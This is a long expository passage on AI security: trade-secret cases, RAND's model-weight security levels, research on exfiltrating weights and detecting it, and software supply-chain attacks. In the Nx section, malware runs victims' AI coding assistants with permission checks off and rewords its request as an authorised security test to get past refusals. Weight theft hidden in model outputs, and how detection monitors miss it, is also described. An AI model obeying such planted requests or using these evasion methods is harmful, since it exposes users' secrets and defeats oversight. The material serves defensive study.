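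According to the indictment, Google became suspicious in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files from China. He told an investigator that he wanted them as a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Google found the earlier uploads only when it searched his network history, after learning that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. The evidence had been in Google's records for more than a year. Blocking uploads from work laptops to personal accounts might have stopped him at the start, and comparing badge records with login locations might have exposed the trick with the intern.

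The 2024 indictment accused Ding of stealing trade secrets in more than 500 files. In 2025 prosecutors raised the number of files to more than 1,000 and added charges of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. They cited his application to a government-backed programme for attracting technical talent as evidence of his ties to the Chinese state. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict him on all seven counts of economic espionage and all seven of trade-secret theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

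On 20 August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions, so only half of that verdict still stands. He ruled that the evidence did not prove Ding knew or intended, while he was taking the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Most of the evidence about the talent programme concerned the months after he took them. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

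The judge was harsher at the sentencing on 1 September, calling the theft "systematic" and "brazen". He sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for what Ding had done. In American federal courts that range depends heavily on the victim's financial loss, so the low range suggests that the court counted little or no such loss, even though the files described some of the most advanced data centres in the world.

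Ding must also pay Google about $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports his fine as $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

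### The xAI suits

Employees also move between American rivals, and disputes over secrets they may have taken usually go to the civil courts. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied secrets of its Grok models to his own devices before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this and called the suit harassment.

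In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI but allowed xAI to file a revised complaint. She found that xAI had made allegations about its former employees but had not described any misconduct by OpenAI. A company in xAI's position would find such misconduct hard to show, because it can search its own records for copied files but can't see whether a rival has used them.

### A commercial matter

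In 2022 and 2023, most people in the industry saw losses like these as a commercial problem that might embarrass a company or help a competitor catch up sooner. Few thought a stolen model could endanger the public. In its first statement on the theft, Nvidia told customers it expected no disruption to its business.

This was still a common view in mid-2024, when The New York Times revealed the OpenAI break-in. Studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found that their models were not significantly more dangerous than search engines. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the paper that if someone else got hold of the company's latest technology, it would "probably not" do great harm to society. She thought it might speed things up for a criminal later on, but called that "really speculative". Meta let anyone download its models, partly because it thought the dangers were small.

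Others thought the companies should prepare for models that did not exist yet. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama, argued that unlikely disasters deserved serious attention if they would do enough harm. By then OpenAI had appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were tightening their security.

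## 2024 and 2025: Protecting model weights becomes a separate problem

In May 2024, when many in the industry still saw theft as a commercial matter, RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to protect model weights from attackers as capable as a foreign intelligence service. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the study, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. Most of the others came from national security agencies and the security industry.

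RAND chose to study weights partly because they are easier to protect than a company's other secrets. Weights are stored in huge files that few people need to copy, whereas an engineer can memorise a model's architecture.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

The study lists 38 attack methods in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code on the company's machines, using someone else's credentials, breaking the system that checks credentials, and bypassing it, for example by finding a second, badly protected copy of the weights. The other five are attacks on AI software and models, spying on isolated networks or on the signals computers give off, physical break-ins, supply-chain attacks, and recruiting or coercing people. The methods range from guessing passwords to seizing the data centre by military force.

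Most of the methods had already worked against real targets, though not always against AI companies. The intruders who breached the password manager LastPass started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. RAND also mentions a USB cable, sold for $180, that can give an attacker remote control of the device it is plugged into.

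RAND (2024) then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. It gave an amateur a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a company's machine-learning software, and the strongest state a more than 80 percent chance. Tricking employees is much easier, and RAND gave even an amateur a 40 to 60 percent chance. Most amateurs would fail at bribery, but a criminal group would have a 60 to 80 percent chance.

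These figures are expert judgements, not measured success rates. RAND sorted the experts' opinions into five bands of 20 percentage points each and looked for the centre of opinion instead of calculating an average. The estimates assume the victim is an average technology company with basic security. They also count an attack as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so an 80 percent score does not mean an 80 percent chance of stealing the model. The experts agreed more about amateurs and criminals than about states, whose operations rarely become public.

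### Five security levels

RAND defined five classes of attacker and matched a security level to each. The second class is a single professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. The fourth is a capable state running a routine operation with about 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million. The leading states can run more than 100 such operations a year.

| Level | What it should withstand | Examples of what it requires |
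|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard security products, a second login step, a record of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Lone professionals, and gangs making a low-priority attempt | Weights only on servers, hardware login keys, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Organised criminals and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, two people to approve sensitive code, staff screening |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
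| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the strongest states | A completely isolated network or specialised hardware to hold the weights, armed guards |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. From SL3 upwards, RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, each of which should protect the weights even if all the others fail. SL3 needs two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight, because a strong state may know of several flaws that nobody else has discovered.

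RAND concluded that no company could reach SL5 at the time. Some of the equipment did not exist, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), an attempt to specify this highest level in detail, draws on US government standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence and for shielding against radio signals.

The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but not on the top two. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND intended the levels as a guide for comparing defences, not as a certification standard.

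### Fewer copies and fewer people

A company can't protect copies of its model weights that it doesn't know about. At SL2, it either prevents stray copies or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3, it keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and making another full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. A company can also plant a fake weights file that sets off an alarm when someone opens it, though many experts doubt that such decoys work.

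One of the main disagreements was over how many people should have access to the weights. Some experts said a company could not secure its weights unless it cut the number to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or impractical. For SL3, RAND suggested that up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights with limited output, and that only 20 could copy them.

Hardened interfaces make weights easier to protect by letting people use them without reading them. A customer sends text and gets text back. Researchers who want to adjust a model can send it numbers and receive the results of a calculation. These interfaces are easy to get wrong. A function that returns one weight at a time might look harmless, but a program could call it a trillion times and rebuild the whole file.

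For researchers who need more freedom, RAND suggested limiting how much data each account can send out per month, such as one gigabyte for each of at most 50 accounts. Someone using one account would need 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model. If all 50 account holders worked together, or one intruder controlled all their accounts, removing the model would take 20 months.

Two-person approval might have stopped the intruder on Ruta's laptop, but an intruder with two stolen accounts could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. SL4 therefore adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours, so other people have time to notice the change and block it.

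Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running. A company can encrypt stored weights, but the computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the computer may then be able to read them from memory. With confidential computing, a protected area inside the chip creates the decryption key and never releases it. The chip runs only code that the company has checked and signed, and that code sends out only the model's answers.

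The experts overwhelmingly supported this idea, but it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. The versions built into AI chips did not yet protect against someone who could tamper with the hardware. *AI Security Priorities* proposes more research on special hardware to hold the weights where confidential computing is not strong enough, such as at sensitive national security sites.

In 2024, RAND listed priority measures for protecting model weights, including keeping fewer copies, giving fewer people access, hardening interfaces and using confidential computing. It said AI companies had not widely adopted these measures, but thought the companies could put all of them in place within a year.

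### How long it takes to steal a trillion numbers

The weights file is large, which helps defenders. If a company limits how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights, a thief needs more time to copy them and the company has a better chance of noticing.

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte. Sending that file takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second and about three months at one megabit per second. A five-gigabyte archive of source code is 200 times smaller, so at the same speed it takes 1/200 of the time to send.

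| Speed of the connection | 1 terabyte of weights | 5 gigabytes of code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | about 2.2 hours | 40 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | about 93 days | about 11 hours |

At the slower speed, a security team has three months to notice the theft of the weights but only one night to notice the theft of the code. RAND's SL4 is much stricter, limiting the data that all connections together may carry in a year to a small part of the size of the weights, such as 5 percent. At that rate, stealing the weights would take 20 years, but stealing the code archive would take about five weeks, and a thousand characters describing a training method would take less than a second.

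Code and methods therefore need other protection, such as limits on who can read them. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's approach to algorithmic secrets as well, with a separate set of five levels and 44 methods of attack.

A limit also has to be high enough to serve customers. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A service with 100 million such users would send three terabytes of text a day, three times the size of the model in the example. A one-megabit-per-second connection could serve only about 360,000 of them.

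A large service therefore needs many connections, and a thief may be able to use more than one. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server had its own limit of one megabit per second, the attacker could copy the whole terabyte in about 13 minutes. The company therefore has to limit the total sent across all connections as well as the speed of each one.

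RAND's experts disagreed about whether output limits could work. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would hardly affect legitimate customers. Others said the limits would not stop thieves and would seriously harm the service.

A company could reduce the harm by compressing answers before they leave the protected servers and expanding them outside. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, found that asking a model to shorten its answer and then compressing the result reduced the text to about 3 percent of its original size. This would let the company set a much lower limit on outgoing data, but it would need more computing power and customers would get a reworded answer.

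The same researchers tried sending even less. A small model outside the protected servers drafted an answer, then sent a larger model ten yes-or-no questions about it. Only the ten replies had to leave the servers. On easier tests, the small model then correctly answered 23 to 72 percent of the questions that only the stronger models had got right at first. But on several tests it did nearly as well when it answered its own ten questions, so much of the improvement came from having it work through the problem again.

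### Smaller files and hidden messages

Thieves can also compress model weights, and much further than companies do. Companies shrink models to make them cheaper to run, but usually by no more than a factor of four, because the smaller version still has to work quickly. A thief can compress the weights more heavily and repair the damage later with some extra training. Brown and colleagues estimate that this could make a stolen file 16 to 100 times smaller.

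They tested the idea on a small open model with 1.5 billion weights. They compressed it from 16 bits per weight to about 1.15, then retrained it on roughly 0.01 percent as much text as its developers had used. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. At 1.15 bits per weight, the trillion weights in the earlier example would take 13 days to transfer over a one-megabit connection, instead of 93.

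The results were weaker for a larger model with seven billion weights. Its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent when the researchers compressed it to about 1.5 bits per weight, although they gave it much less retraining. The highest estimates of compression come from measuring how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals. The researchers did not fully test how well that model worked afterwards, and nobody knows how well the most advanced models would work after such compression. RAND had already advised companies to assume that the useful size of their weights was at most a tenth of the file size.

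An attacker may also hide the weights in the model's ordinary answers. A language model writes one token at a time and often has several reasonable choices for the next one. An attacker who controls the server can use these choices as a code, with one token standing for a 0 and another for a 1. The answers still read normally, and the attacker collects them through customer accounts.

Brown and colleagues estimated how long this would take for a model with 1.8 trillion weights. At the top of their range, the attacker has 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data in each answer. If each account receives ten pages of text and one image a day, stealing the uncompressed weights takes about 118 days. Compressing them by a factor of 32 cuts this to less than four days. With text alone, it takes more than 16 years without compression and about six months with it. These estimates are rough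 and apply to an attacker who has already broken into the server. Brown and colleagues also assume that the daily chance of detection is only 0.1 percent and doesn't rise when the attacker sends more.

A company can check a model's answers for hidden messages by regenerating some of them on a second, trusted server. The choice between possible tokens depends on random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed, so the same prompt and seed should produce the same answer. The check isn't exact, because tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic sometimes change a token even when nobody has interfered.

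Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues found that such a check could slow the theft by a factor of more than 200. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day.

A patient attacker can still hide a little data among the harmless differences. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a monitor that adds up weak evidence from many answers. When the attacker did not know the seed, the monitor typically raised the alarm after 6 to 14 answers and gave no false alarms in the tests. When the attacker knew the seed and changed only the closest choices, it missed some attacks even after 250 answers.

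In one of the missed attacks, the attacker sent about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a terabyte would take more than 200 trillion tokens, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400, roughly the length of a long magazine article. Slowing the transfer of the weights doesn't help if the thief already has an encrypted copy and needs only the key.

A company can also mark the weights to help trace a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues took a tenth of a second to hide a record of the time and server in one part of a model. The mark survived further training, but they did not test whether a thief looking for it could remove it. Such a mark could help a company find out where a theft happened, but would not prevent it.

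### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025

Anthropic's safety policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic calls the sets of protections AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's similarly named levels. Until May 2025, all of Anthropic's models had ASL-2 protection, which covered opportunistic attempts to steal the weights.

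That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protection. The company had not established that the model needed this protection, but could no longer rule it out. Its main concern was that someone might use a model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Besides filters on dangerous conversations, ASL-3 included more than 100 security controls. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and employees' computers could run only approved programs.

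Anthropic also introduced what it called preliminary limits on outgoing data. If an unusual amount of data was leaving the protected servers, its security systems could block the transfer. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even an intruder deep inside its systems would find it very hard to take the weights unnoticed. To set up the limits, the company also had to learn where its data was going.

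The ASL-3 measures were meant to stop sophisticated attackers who did not work for a state, such as organised criminals. They did not cover foreign intelligence services, which had worried Aschenbrenner at OpenAI two years earlier. Anthropic also said it needed to do more about sophisticated insiders, a group that RAND had said SL3 should stop.

OpenAI's changes became public in July 2025, when the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced stricter control of sensitive information and more thorough vetting of staff. The newspaper relied on several unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

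OpenAI reportedly called part of this "information tenting", meaning that only employees assigned to a project could learn its details. *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (Gülen, 2025) gives the development of the o1 model as an example. According to *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* (McKay), the company also installed fingerprint scanners in its offices and kept some of its technology on computers that never connected to the internet. Futurism adds that other outside connections needed approval, and that OpenAI had strengthened security at its data centres.

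Several accounts link the changes to DeepSeek, which released a model in January 2025 that OpenAI said was trained on answers from OpenAI's models. Fear of DeepSeek may have sped up the changes, but at least some of the secrecy came earlier, since OpenAI had released the first version of o1 in September 2024. Fingerprint scanners would not have prevented the copying OpenAI complained about, because distillation requires only ordinary access to a model.

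Other companies promised less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers had made no public commitments on security at all.

### How much secrecy is worth

Some people thought even these measures fell far short. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) argues that the leading AI companies resemble private nuclear facilities more than ordinary businesses, and that no company can defend itself alone against a determined state. Arnold would leave low-risk models almost unregulated, but would have the government inspect the data centres of the most dangerous ones, vet the staff, and treat both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

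Arnold's strongest argument is that secure data centres and trustworthy supplies of hardware take years to build, while models improve within months. A government that waits for proof that a model is dangerous may therefore be unable to protect it in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that some measures, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years.

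The evidence that China has already stolen important models is weaker. Arnold cites a 2025 report in which Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI risks, found serious weaknesses at every stage of developing a model. Arnold adds that Chinese intelligence "probably" already has access to critical secrets, including weights. Arnold infers this from China's abilities and past behaviour, not from a confirmed theft, although a careful spy would try to leave no sign of one.

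According to Arnold, supporters of lighter rules answer that AI companies already have good reasons to protect themselves. They would rely on export controls to slow China down and let American companies innovate faster. Amodei proposed a compromise requiring companies to publish their safety tests and plans, but Arnold objects that publishing a plan doesn't keep spies out.

Protecting weights also makes research harder. The SL4 and SL5 measures that most divided RAND's experts were those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Popular AI software depends on so much outside code that it would probably fail the strict reviews required at SL4. Even SL3 would rule out common tools for finding faults in models and studying how they work internally, because these tools can read all the weights. Safety researchers use the same tools. They could work in an isolated room,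 but RAND acknowledges that this is expensive and hard to scale.

Another argument for restraint is that stolen weights lose their value. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues point out that if a theft takes months or years, the model may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it. This offers less protection against a faster theft. If the cost of matching a model falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a model that costs $100 million to match when the theft begins would cost about $95 million to match after two weeks, $70 million after 93 days and $47 million after 200 days.

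That calculation measures what the model is worth to a competitor. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after a better model comes out.

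## 2024 and 2025: Exposed keys and poisoned AI developer tools

The break-ins and leaks that came to light in 2024 and 2025 mostly happened on a site where developers share models, in free add-ons and packages, and in old code that still held working keys. These are separate from the servers where a company keeps its weights, which RAND's security levels concern. Most of the attackers wanted passwords and keys, and few seem to have been looking for a model.

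### Model files that run code

Developers save a model to a file and load it again later, often on another machine. Many AI programs do this with pickle, a format that comes with the Python programming language. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever the programmer saved, and the computer carries them out as it loads the file. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) explains that this lets pickle store nearly any Python object, but also lets anyone who can edit the file add their own instructions. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model file with an extra command at the start that would erase everything on the developer's machine when the model was loaded. A thief would more likely copy the passwords and let the model load normally.

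Safer formats such as Safetensors remove this danger because they hold the model's numbers and a description of how they fit together, with no code to run. A developer may still run a harmful program that comes with a model.

Pickle is still common. *PickleBall* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, found that developers who convert a model to Safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside it. *PickleFuzzer* cites a count in which monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. Some of those repositories also offer a safe copy, so the figure doesn't show how many people loaded a pickle file.

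Hugging Face scans uploaded files and warns users about suspicious ones. *DITTO* (2026) collected the scan results for 8,859 pickle files in popular new repositories. The scanners had labelled 5,840 of them safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 unsafe. In January 2025, however, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had missed. According to CNCF's *nullifAI*, each contained code that connected the user's computer to an attacker's. CyberScoop reports that Hugging Face quickly removed both models and improved the scanner. Anyone could have downloaded them, and nothing suggests that the attacker was targeting a particular AI company.

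### The secrets on Hugging Face Spaces

Hugging Face also runs Spaces, a service where people put AI applications online. An application may need an API key to use a model, or a token to open a private repository, so Spaces lets the application's owner store these secrets privately. In the last week of May 2024, Hugging Face discovered that someone had accessed the service without authorisation.

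Hugging Face confirmed the intrusion in its *Space secrets leak disclosure* but said only that it suspected the intruder had accessed some of the secrets. It did not say how many customers were affected, and TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* gave no figure either. Hugging Face also did not say who was responsible or what they wanted, though the intruder chose an AI company's service that held many AI developers' keys.

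Hugging Face cancelled some of its own tokens and emailed their owners. It could not cancel keys issued by other companies, so a customer who had stored an OpenAI key there would have had to replace it through OpenAI. Hugging Face also removed organisation-wide tokens, which had made it harder to trace who did what, and recommended tokens with narrower permissions, which limit what a thief can do. The company told the public, law enforcement and data protection authorities about the incident within days.

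### NullBulge and the art tool

That same spring, a free extension appeared for ComfyUI, a popular program for making pictures with AI. According to SentinelOne's *NullBulge*, it installed doctored copies of the software libraries that programs use to reach OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The copies took passwords from the user's browser and sent them out through Discord, a chat service. The attacker also put similar tools on Hugging Face.

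A group called NullBulge took credit and said it was protecting artists from AI. SentinelOne, a security company, thought the motive was money, because NullBulge was also selling stolen OpenAI keys. NullBulge claimed to have hijacked the extension from another developer. SentinelOne suspected that this developer was NullBulge under another name but lacked the evidence to confirm it.

The group turned out to be one man in California. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee's Computer* (2025) identifies him as Ryan Mitchell Kramer, 25, who had posed as a member of a Russian group. In his plea agreement, he admitted posting the program himself, which supports SentinelOne's suspicion.

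One of the people who downloaded it worked for Disney. Kramer got into the employee's personal computer, then into an online account where the employee kept personal and work passwords. He used them to get into Disney's Slack and download about 1.1 terabytes from thousands of channels. When the employee ignored his threats, Kramer published the files along with the employee's bank and medical records. He admitted breaking into the computers of at least two other people. In 2026 a judge sentenced him to one year and three months, according to MyNewsLA.

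Kramer targeted people who used AI tools, as 404 Media pointed out. He used OpenAI's and Anthropic's names for his fake libraries but is not known to have broken into either company. Some accounts make the attack sound more specific to AI than it was. Owen-Jackson writes in *How cyber criminals are compromising AI software supply chains*, an article on IBM's website, that NullBulge set out to poison the data sets used to train models. The SentinelOne research behind the article describes poisoned software but no poisoned training data.

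### Two ways into Ultralytics

Ultralytics makes models that recognise objects in pictures, and its Python package had about 61 million downloads by December 2024. That month an attacker published four malicious versions of the package, two through the company's build pipeline and two outside it.

Anyone can propose changes to an open project on GitHub, and Ultralytics' pipeline automatically ran some steps on each proposal. The attacker hid commands in the name of a proposed change, and the pipeline ran them with the project's permissions. The attacker used this access to plant files in the pipeline's cache, which stores material for later jobs to reuse. When Ultralytics made its next release, the pipeline built the planted files into the package. The project had fixed the flaw that let the attacker run commands in August 2024, but accidentally reintroduced it ten days after announcing the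 fix.

The added code mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer, which made it easy to notice. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) report in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that Google Colab, which runs people's code on Google's computers, banned some users for suspected abuse.

Ultralytics published clean versions, but the attacker then uploaded two more malicious ones directly to PyPI. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker used an old publishing token that nobody had cancelled and that the pipeline could still access. Ultralytics had already moved to short-lived tokens, an arrangement called trusted publishing, and probably no longer needed the old one. One of the two new versions collected environment variables, as the fake PyTorch package had. The free service that received this data kept only the first 100 messages, and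 Schulz and colleagues found that it reached that limit for Linux machines in 43 seconds.

Publishing records helped investigators tell the two attacks apart. The first two malicious versions had signed statements showing that they came from Ultralytics' pipeline, while the other two had none. An installer that rejected packages without such a statement would have stopped only the second pair. To stop the first, Ultralytics would have had to prevent outsiders' proposed changes from using its permissions and avoid shared caches when building a release. According to Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, the investigator William Woodruff did not consider the attack sophisticated, and the weakness had been public knowledge since 2021.

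The attacker targeted an AI company's package but showed no interest in its models. Schulz and colleagues also checked reports that malicious model files were involved in the attack, and concluded that Hugging Face's scanners had flagged harmless files.

### What researchers found in the open

In January 2025, as the R1 model was making DeepSeek famous, researchers at the security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's defences from outside. Within minutes they found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January, including users' chats and secret keys in plain text.

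A visitor had full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might have been able to copy other files from the server, though Wiz did not try this. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz warned it, and Fortune (2025) and other outlets covered the discovery. Wiz reported no theft, but outside researchers would have had trouble telling whether someone else had already gained access. A password, or a rule blocking connections from the internet, would have prevented the exposure.

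Wiz had chosen DeepSeek because it was in the news. It then searched more companies and published the results that November in its *Exposure Report*. The report covered the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies that includes Anthropic, except the few with no presence on GitHub. The researchers looked for passwords, keys and tokens in places that ordinary scans often miss, such as old versions of files, deleted copies of repositories, and the logs of build pipelines. They also searched the personal repositories of people who appeared to work for each company.

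Wiz found verified leaks at 65 percent of the companies, or roughly 30 of them. One company had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub, yet Wiz found a leak there. Wiz found no leak at another company with 60 public repositories, which suggests a company can share a lot of code safely if it manages its keys well.

ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices, had left a key to its own service in a settings file for AI tools. LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, had exposed keys that could be used to list the members of its organisation. Both companies fixed the problem promptly. The most serious leak was at a company that did not let Wiz name it. A token in a deleted copy of a repository gave access to about 1,000 of the company's private models, and other keys exposed the training data for many of those models.

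Wiz did not say how valuable those models were or whether a thief had used the token. Still, the case shows why RAND wanted companies to track down every copy of their weights. Two-person approval on a company's own servers does not protect a copy kept on an outside site if someone accidentally publishes the token that gives access to it.

Almost half of Wiz's warnings either failed to reach the company or got no reply. Many companies had no official channel for such reports, so an outsider who finds a working key may have no easy way to get it cancelled.

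Wiz sells security products, including tools that search code for leaked secrets, so it benefits when companies worry about leaks. In its 65 percent figure, Wiz also counts a company with one minor leak the same as the company with 1,000 exposed models. Wiz didn't run the same search on comparable software companies outside AI, so the figure can't show that AI companies are more careless than others.

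### Nx and the victims' own assistants

Programmers install Nx, a set of free tools for building and testing software, about six million times a week. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm, where they remained for four hours.

The break-in resembled the first Ultralytics attack. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the project's own account, that the attacker put commands in the title of a proposed change, and an automatic check of the title ran them. The commands gave the attacker a token that allowed changes to the repository. They used it to replace a script in the release process and start that process, and the new script stole the project's npm publishing token. The malicious packages had no signed statement of origin, which helped Nx work out that they had not come through its pipeline. But npm didn't require such a statement,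 so people's computers installed the packages anyway.

The malware collected credentials and uploaded them to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. It also looked for three AI coding assistants: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q. If it found one, it started the assistant with its permission checks turned off and asked it to list files likely to contain cryptocurrency wallets, keys or settings.

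Using the victims' AI assistants added little to what the attackers stole. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* estimates that about half of the victims had at least one assistant installed. Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default limits on which folders it could read blocked almost a quarter of its attempts. In many other cases, the assistant searched only Nx's own folder and found nothing sensitive. The method succeeded in under a quarter of cases. It yielded more than 20,000 files, but these contained fewer than 100 different working secrets, most of them for AI services and cloud platforms.

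The attacker rewrote the request twice during the attack. One version claimed that the search was an authorised security test, and Wiz linked that wording to refusals. Aur0ra's hackers made a similar claim the next year with more success, but they were at the keyboard and could try again when the agent refused.

Ordinary searching did much more damage. Wiz counted over 1,700 users with leaked secrets. According to The Hacker News (2025), the security company GitGuardian found 2,349 different secrets, mostly for GitHub but also for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI services. Within days, someone used the stolen GitHub tokens to publish more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. Two thirds of those accounts belonged to organisations.

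Cancelling the stolen tokens faster would have limited this second wave. More than a day after GitHub removed the repositories that held the stolen secrets, almost 90 percent of the GitHub tokens in them still worked. GitHub then cancelled tokens in bulk, which left about 5 percent valid. Wiz contacted more than 50 badly affected organisations, and most had not known they were victims.

People throughout the software industry use Nx, and the attacker did not single out AI companies. An earlier attacker targeted an AI product, breaking into the repository of a coding tool made by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and adding a harmful command. AWS said the command did not succeed on customers' systems, according to Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*.

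### The Shai-Hulud worms

The attacker on Nx had to break into the project to publish the poisoned packages. Three weeks later, a worm automated that part of the work. A worm is a malicious program that spreads by itself. This one became known as Shai-Hulud, after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*, because it put stolen credentials in public repositories with that name. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the American government's cybersecurity agency, and GitHub's own account describe how it spread:

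1. A developer installs a poisoned package, and the installation starts the worm.
2. The worm searches the computer for credentials, including tokens for GitHub and npm and keys to cloud accounts.
3. It sends the credentials to the attacker and also posts them in a public repository.
4. It uses the npm token to log in as the developer.
5. It adds itself to other packages that the developer can publish, and releases the altered packages as new versions.
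6. Other developers install those versions, and the process starts again on their machines.

A developer who maintains ten packages can pass the worm to the users of all ten without noticing. Those users trust the packages because the developer has published good ones for years.

On 23 September 2025, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) traced the outbreak to one package and reported over 180 affected packages. CISA's alert, published the same day, reported over 500. GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads that contained traces of the worm.

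GitHub announced in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) that publishing tokens would soon expire after seven days and that developers who published from their own computers would need a second login step. It also urged projects to adopt trusted publishing. These changes leave fewer useful tokens for a worm to steal, but they would not have stopped the first attack on Ultralytics, in which the project's own pipeline published the malicious versions.

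A second worm struck on 24 November, about two weeks before npm was due to cancel its oldest kind of token. In *Shai Hulud Launches Second Supply-Chain Attack*, Eriksen says he thinks the attacker wanted to attack once more before the deadline. This worm ran earlier in the installation, which Unit 42 says greatly widened its reach. It could also try to destroy the user's files.

Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) draws on more than 30,000 repositories of stolen data, many of them duplicates. Judging by the settings recorded in them, only 23 percent of infections were on developers' computers. Most of the rest were on build machines, which install packages automatically, often many times a day. Two popular packages, from the software maker Postman and the AsyncAPI project, caused more than 60 percent of the infections.

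If the second worm found no GitHub credentials on a machine, it used those of an earlier victim and posted the new data under that person's account. A company could therefore check its own accounts and find nothing while its secrets were public in a stranger's. The worm was also supposed to steal the contents of victims' cloud secret stores, but Wiz found no data from them and blames a programming error.

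The worm's damage depended on what each infected machine could reach. Postman lost control of 17 packages for about six hours, but Chehab says in *Root Cause Analysis* that the worm could not reach customer data because the company keeps its systems separate. At Trigger.dev, which makes software for developers, one engineer's account gave the intruder access to many internal repositories. Colleagues were on Slack discussing another fault when they saw dozens of changes overwrite the company's code. The first change they noticed was under the name of Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux.

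Neither worm specifically targeted AI companies. The second worm's best-known victims, which also included Zapier and PostHog, sell general business and programming software. The worms reached anyone who installed the infected packages, and AI companies use the same package registries as everyone else.

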